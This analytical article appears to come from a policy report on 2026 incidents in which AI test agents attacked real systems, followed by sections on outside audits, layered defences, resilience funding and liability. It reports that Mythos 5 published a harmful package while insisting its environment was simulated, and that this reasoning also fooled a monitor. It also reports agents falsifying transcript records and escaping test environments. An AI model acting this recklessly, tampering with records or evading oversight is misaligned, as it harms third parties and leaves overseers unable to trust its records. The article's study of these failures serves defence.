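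This mistake also weakened the models' own caution. Because Anthropic's instructions said the models had no internet access, a model that found a real company could treat it as part of the exercise. The instructions also set no limits on which systems the model could attack. Anthropic now asks testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", so that the model is still told to stay offline if the isolation fails and the old statement becomes false.

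The other potential layers did not detect the intrusions. Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts afterwards, and the first two affected organisations it reached had noticed nothing. The January case went undiscovered for about seven months. By comparison, Hugging Face detected the intrusion into its systems within days, although that attack was far larger and noisier.

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By September, after rerunning parts of the transcripts with altered evidence, it had concluded that the models were reckless and interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 published a harmful software package that 15 real systems installed. The model had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, but in the reruns, clearer signs that they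 were real did little to change its behaviour until the evidence was unambiguous.

Anthropic then tested which of its protections would have stopped the three cases it had studied in depth. The cyber filters on its public Fable 5 model would have blocked all three, and the classifiers that review an agent's actions in its coding product would have blocked two. A newer monitor, which reads models' reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's argument that nothing was real also misled the monitor. This is a correlated failure, in which one bad argument defeats two layers. OpenAI's new defences also rely heavily on reading models' reasoning, so it has reason to test for the same weakness.

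### The evaluation gap in practice

Anthropic had found no warning of misbehaviour this serious in its audits before release. It had never run a test that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution. Bengio and colleagues had already warned of such gaps between tests and real use.

In these incidents, models did real damage while describing the real internet as a test. A model that behaves recklessly only in simulations is not safe, because it can mistake reality for a simulation. Researchers usually worry instead that a model will behave well because it recognises a test.

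The gap remains even now that Anthropic knows what to look for. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 case, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated. They did better in the simulation, but Anthropic is rightly cautious about how far the result applies to the real world.

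### Who checks the companies' accounts

METR's inquiry at OpenAI was unusually open for this industry, but OpenAI set the inquiry's main limits. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at the company and received about 1,300 transcripts. OpenAI chose the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from the published text. METR says nothing important to its conclusions is missing, except where its report notes otherwise. METR took no payment, but used free access to OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000. It also admits considering how its report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators.

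The inquiry did not cover OpenAI's handling of the incident or its planned fixes. The account of who at OpenAI noticed what therefore relies on the company's own statements, and no outside body has published an assessment of whether the new protections work.

The two accounts are also hard to reconcile on whether agents tampered with records. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI's technical report says that none of the attempts it observed altered the records that its scorers and monitors ultimately use. The two may be describing different records or different attempts. Either way, a record can't serve as an independent check on an agent that can alter it.

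Anthropic's agreement with METR is broader. It initially runs for eight weeks, includes transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and allows employees to share confidential information. In October, Abdullahi (2026) reported in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* that METR's researchers would have the same access to internal systems as employees, and raised questions about the independence of such oversight. Wide access lets investigators find what a company has overlooked, but they depend on the company's goodwill to keep that access. Illinois's compulsory audits could reduce this dependence if auditors can choose what to examine.

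The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results. METR wants companies to track such incidents systematically, and independent researchers to lead or review inquiries into the worst ones. These researchers would need to run the models and study their training data, because transcripts alone rarely show why a model learned to misbehave.

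Incident reports are also useful during an attack. OpenAI and Hugging Face each held part of the evidence for several days without knowing they were investigating the same event. A shared system for comparing stolen logins and affected addresses could have revealed the connection sooner. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues propose shared reporting of this kind, and point out that rival aircraft manufacturers already pool their accident data.

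### Testing the layers together

Testing a layered defence takes several steps, because each can reveal a fault that the others miss:

1. Test each layer alone with planted attacks, to find any that have stopped working.
2. Test all the layers together, and record which one stops each attack.
3. Repeat the test with one layer switched off at a time, to find out how much the defence depends on each.
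4. Measure how long people take to stop an attack after the alarm.

Suppose a company sends 10,000 planted attacks at an AI agent with three layers of protection. The numbers below are invented.

| Layers in use | Attacks that succeed |
|---|---|
| All three | 20 |
| Refusals switched off | 60 |
| Filter switched off | 900 |
| Permission limits switched off | 30 |

Although the company has three layers, it depends mostly on the filter, without which 45 times as many attacks succeed. Dividing the first row by each of the others gives the share of attacks that each layer misses after the other two have failed. This share is about 2% for the filter, 33% for the refusals and 67% for the permission limits. The company should improve the weaker layers or add a different kind of protection, because one flaw in the filter would expose almost everything.

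Such tests have to be large. If no attack succeeds in 3,000 independent attempts, the company can be about 95% confident that the true success rate is below 0.1%, but only for attacks like those it tried. It still needs skilled testers who adapt their methods, and it needs to repeat the tests after each change. OpenAI's technical report warns that protections often lapse through several small, seemingly unrelated changes, and recommends using AI agents to test them continuously.

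Switching off safeguards is dangerous if the remaining layers are weak, as both companies discovered in 2026. Anthropic now asks outside testers for three measures that give the test environment its own layered defence: verifying its isolation before every evaluation, having the model try to escape under close supervision, and using a monitor that can end a run.

Organisations outside the AI industry should test their defences as if the developer's layers had already failed. A hospital could assume that an intruder has an administrator's password, then measure how far a test team gets and how long staff take to restore patient records from an offline copy. Restoring a few files is not an adequate test, because a real attack may also disable the login system and the staff's usual means of communication.

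Joint exercises can reveal gaps between organisations. An election office, a platform and an AI developer could rehearse their response to a false notice about polling hours, and time each step from the first complaint to a correction that voters see. They might find, before a real election, that the platform waits for the office to confirm that the notice is false while the office waits for the platform to send a copy, which delays the correction.

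### Research and money for resilience

The 2026 Singapore Consensus, which followed a meeting in May, had over 100 contributors from 13 countries. The previous edition grouped safety research into assessing risk, developing trustworthy systems and controlling them after release. The new edition adds societal resilience as a fourth area because rising misuse and malfunctions showed that prevention was not enough.

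Its proposals for resilience research include:

- tracking how developers use their newest models internally, where outsiders have no view
- tracing harmful open-weight models to their origins
- building AI tools that help defenders more than attackers
- sharing reports of serious incidents
- giving AI agents identities, so that investigators can trace their actions
- helping institutions recover from disruption and the public resist manipulation

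This is a sensible agenda, but the chapter lists more aims than experiments and does not specify which measure researchers should test first or what result would count as success. It also warns that research alone will not solve the problem, because companies could have prevented many recent incidents with existing methods but lacked the incentive.

Funding for resilience is small compared with investment in AI. Bengio and colleagues list $50 million from OpenAI for AI literacy, community projects and economic opportunity, $10 million from Anthropic for research on economic effects, a $2 million fund from Microsoft and OpenAI, and British grants of up to £4 million in total. These total about $67 million. The UN panel projects that the largest cloud companies will have $770 billion in capital spending in 2026, about 11,500 times as much.

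The ratio is only a rough guide. The commitments cover different periods, and some of the money has little to do with cyberattacks or disinformation. The list also leaves out what hospitals, banks and governments already spend on ordinary security, which also protects against AI-enabled attacks. The total excludes the largest pledge, $25 billion from the OpenAI Foundation, because it covers several causes, including technical solutions for AI resilience, and the share for resilience is unclear. If half of it went to resilience over ten years, that would be $1.25 billion a year, or about 0.16% of the projected capital spending.

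### Why firms underinvest, and what could change it

Companies tend to spend too little on protections that mostly benefit others. Suppose a safeguard costs a developer $1 million a year and prevents $5 million of expected losses, of which the developer would bear only $500,000. Society as a whole would be $4 million better off each year, but the developer would lose $500,000. A competitor that omits the safeguard can also charge less.

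Liability law can shift more of the loss onto the developer. In this example, the safeguard would be worth buying if the law made the developer pay for more than a fifth of the losses. California is trying this approach in court. On 16 November it sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026).

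Liability works less well when victims cannot show which model an attacker used, or when the damage exceeds what the company could pay. A start-up with $10 million in assets has little more financial reason to prevent $1 billion of damage than to prevent $10 million. The threat of lawsuits may also discourage companies from publishing their mistakes, unless the law protects prompt and honest reports.

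Insurers could reward good protection before anything goes wrong by charging less to, for example, a hospital that has tested its backups. But insurers need records of past losses to set prices, and they depend on their customers not all suffering losses at once. If 1,000 hospitals use the same AI product, one flaw could produce 1,000 claims in a week. Insurers may respond by excluding such events, which would leave the largest risks with the public.

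Governments can also use their purchases to strengthen the layers. A health ministry could buy AI products only from suppliers that provide results from tests of the whole system, including tests with one layer switched off, and that promise to report incidents within a day. A small hospital lacks the bargaining power to demand this alone, but hundreds buying together may have it. Procurement has no effect on models that people download for free. For protections that nobody sells yet, such as a safe way to patch old medical scanners, Bengio and colleagues mention advance market commitments, in which governments promise to buy a product if somebody develops it.

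### What a proper trial would look like

All these incentives would work better if buyers, insurers and courts knew which protections were effective. Bengio and colleagues note that many resilience measures have never been systematically evaluated in an AI setting, so for now these groups have to rely mostly on figures from ordinary cybersecurity and from experiments with older kinds of false news.

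A trial could test whether security keys, combined with a rule that help desks must call staff back before resetting an account, protect hospitals against AI-assisted intruders. Researchers would recruit hospitals and give both measures to a randomly chosen half immediately and to the rest a year later. With each hospital's consent, a professional team would then try to break in, using AI in only some attempts. Assessors who did not know which group a hospital belonged to would note whether the team reached patient records. The researchers would also count how often the measures locked staff out of systems they needed.

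If the team reached patient records in 40% of unprotected hospitals and 20% of protected ones, a trial with about 82 hospitals in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Testing whether the measures work less well against AI than against people alone would take several times as many hospitals.

A trial that waited for real attacks would have to be far larger than one that simulated them. If 2% of hospitals suffered a serious attack each year and the measures halved that rate, researchers would need about 2,300 hospitals in each group to detect the effect within a year. Simulated attacks are therefore more practical, although the result depends on how closely the test team imitates real criminals.

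For disinformation, researchers could randomly assign whole towns to receive warnings about manipulation, since neighbours talk to one another. A month later, they would show volunteers a mixture of true reports and AI-made false ones, and have some of them talk to a persuasive chatbot. They would need to measure belief in the true reports as well, in case the warnings had made people doubt everything. They would also have to correct each falsehood before the volunteers left, to avoid spreading it.
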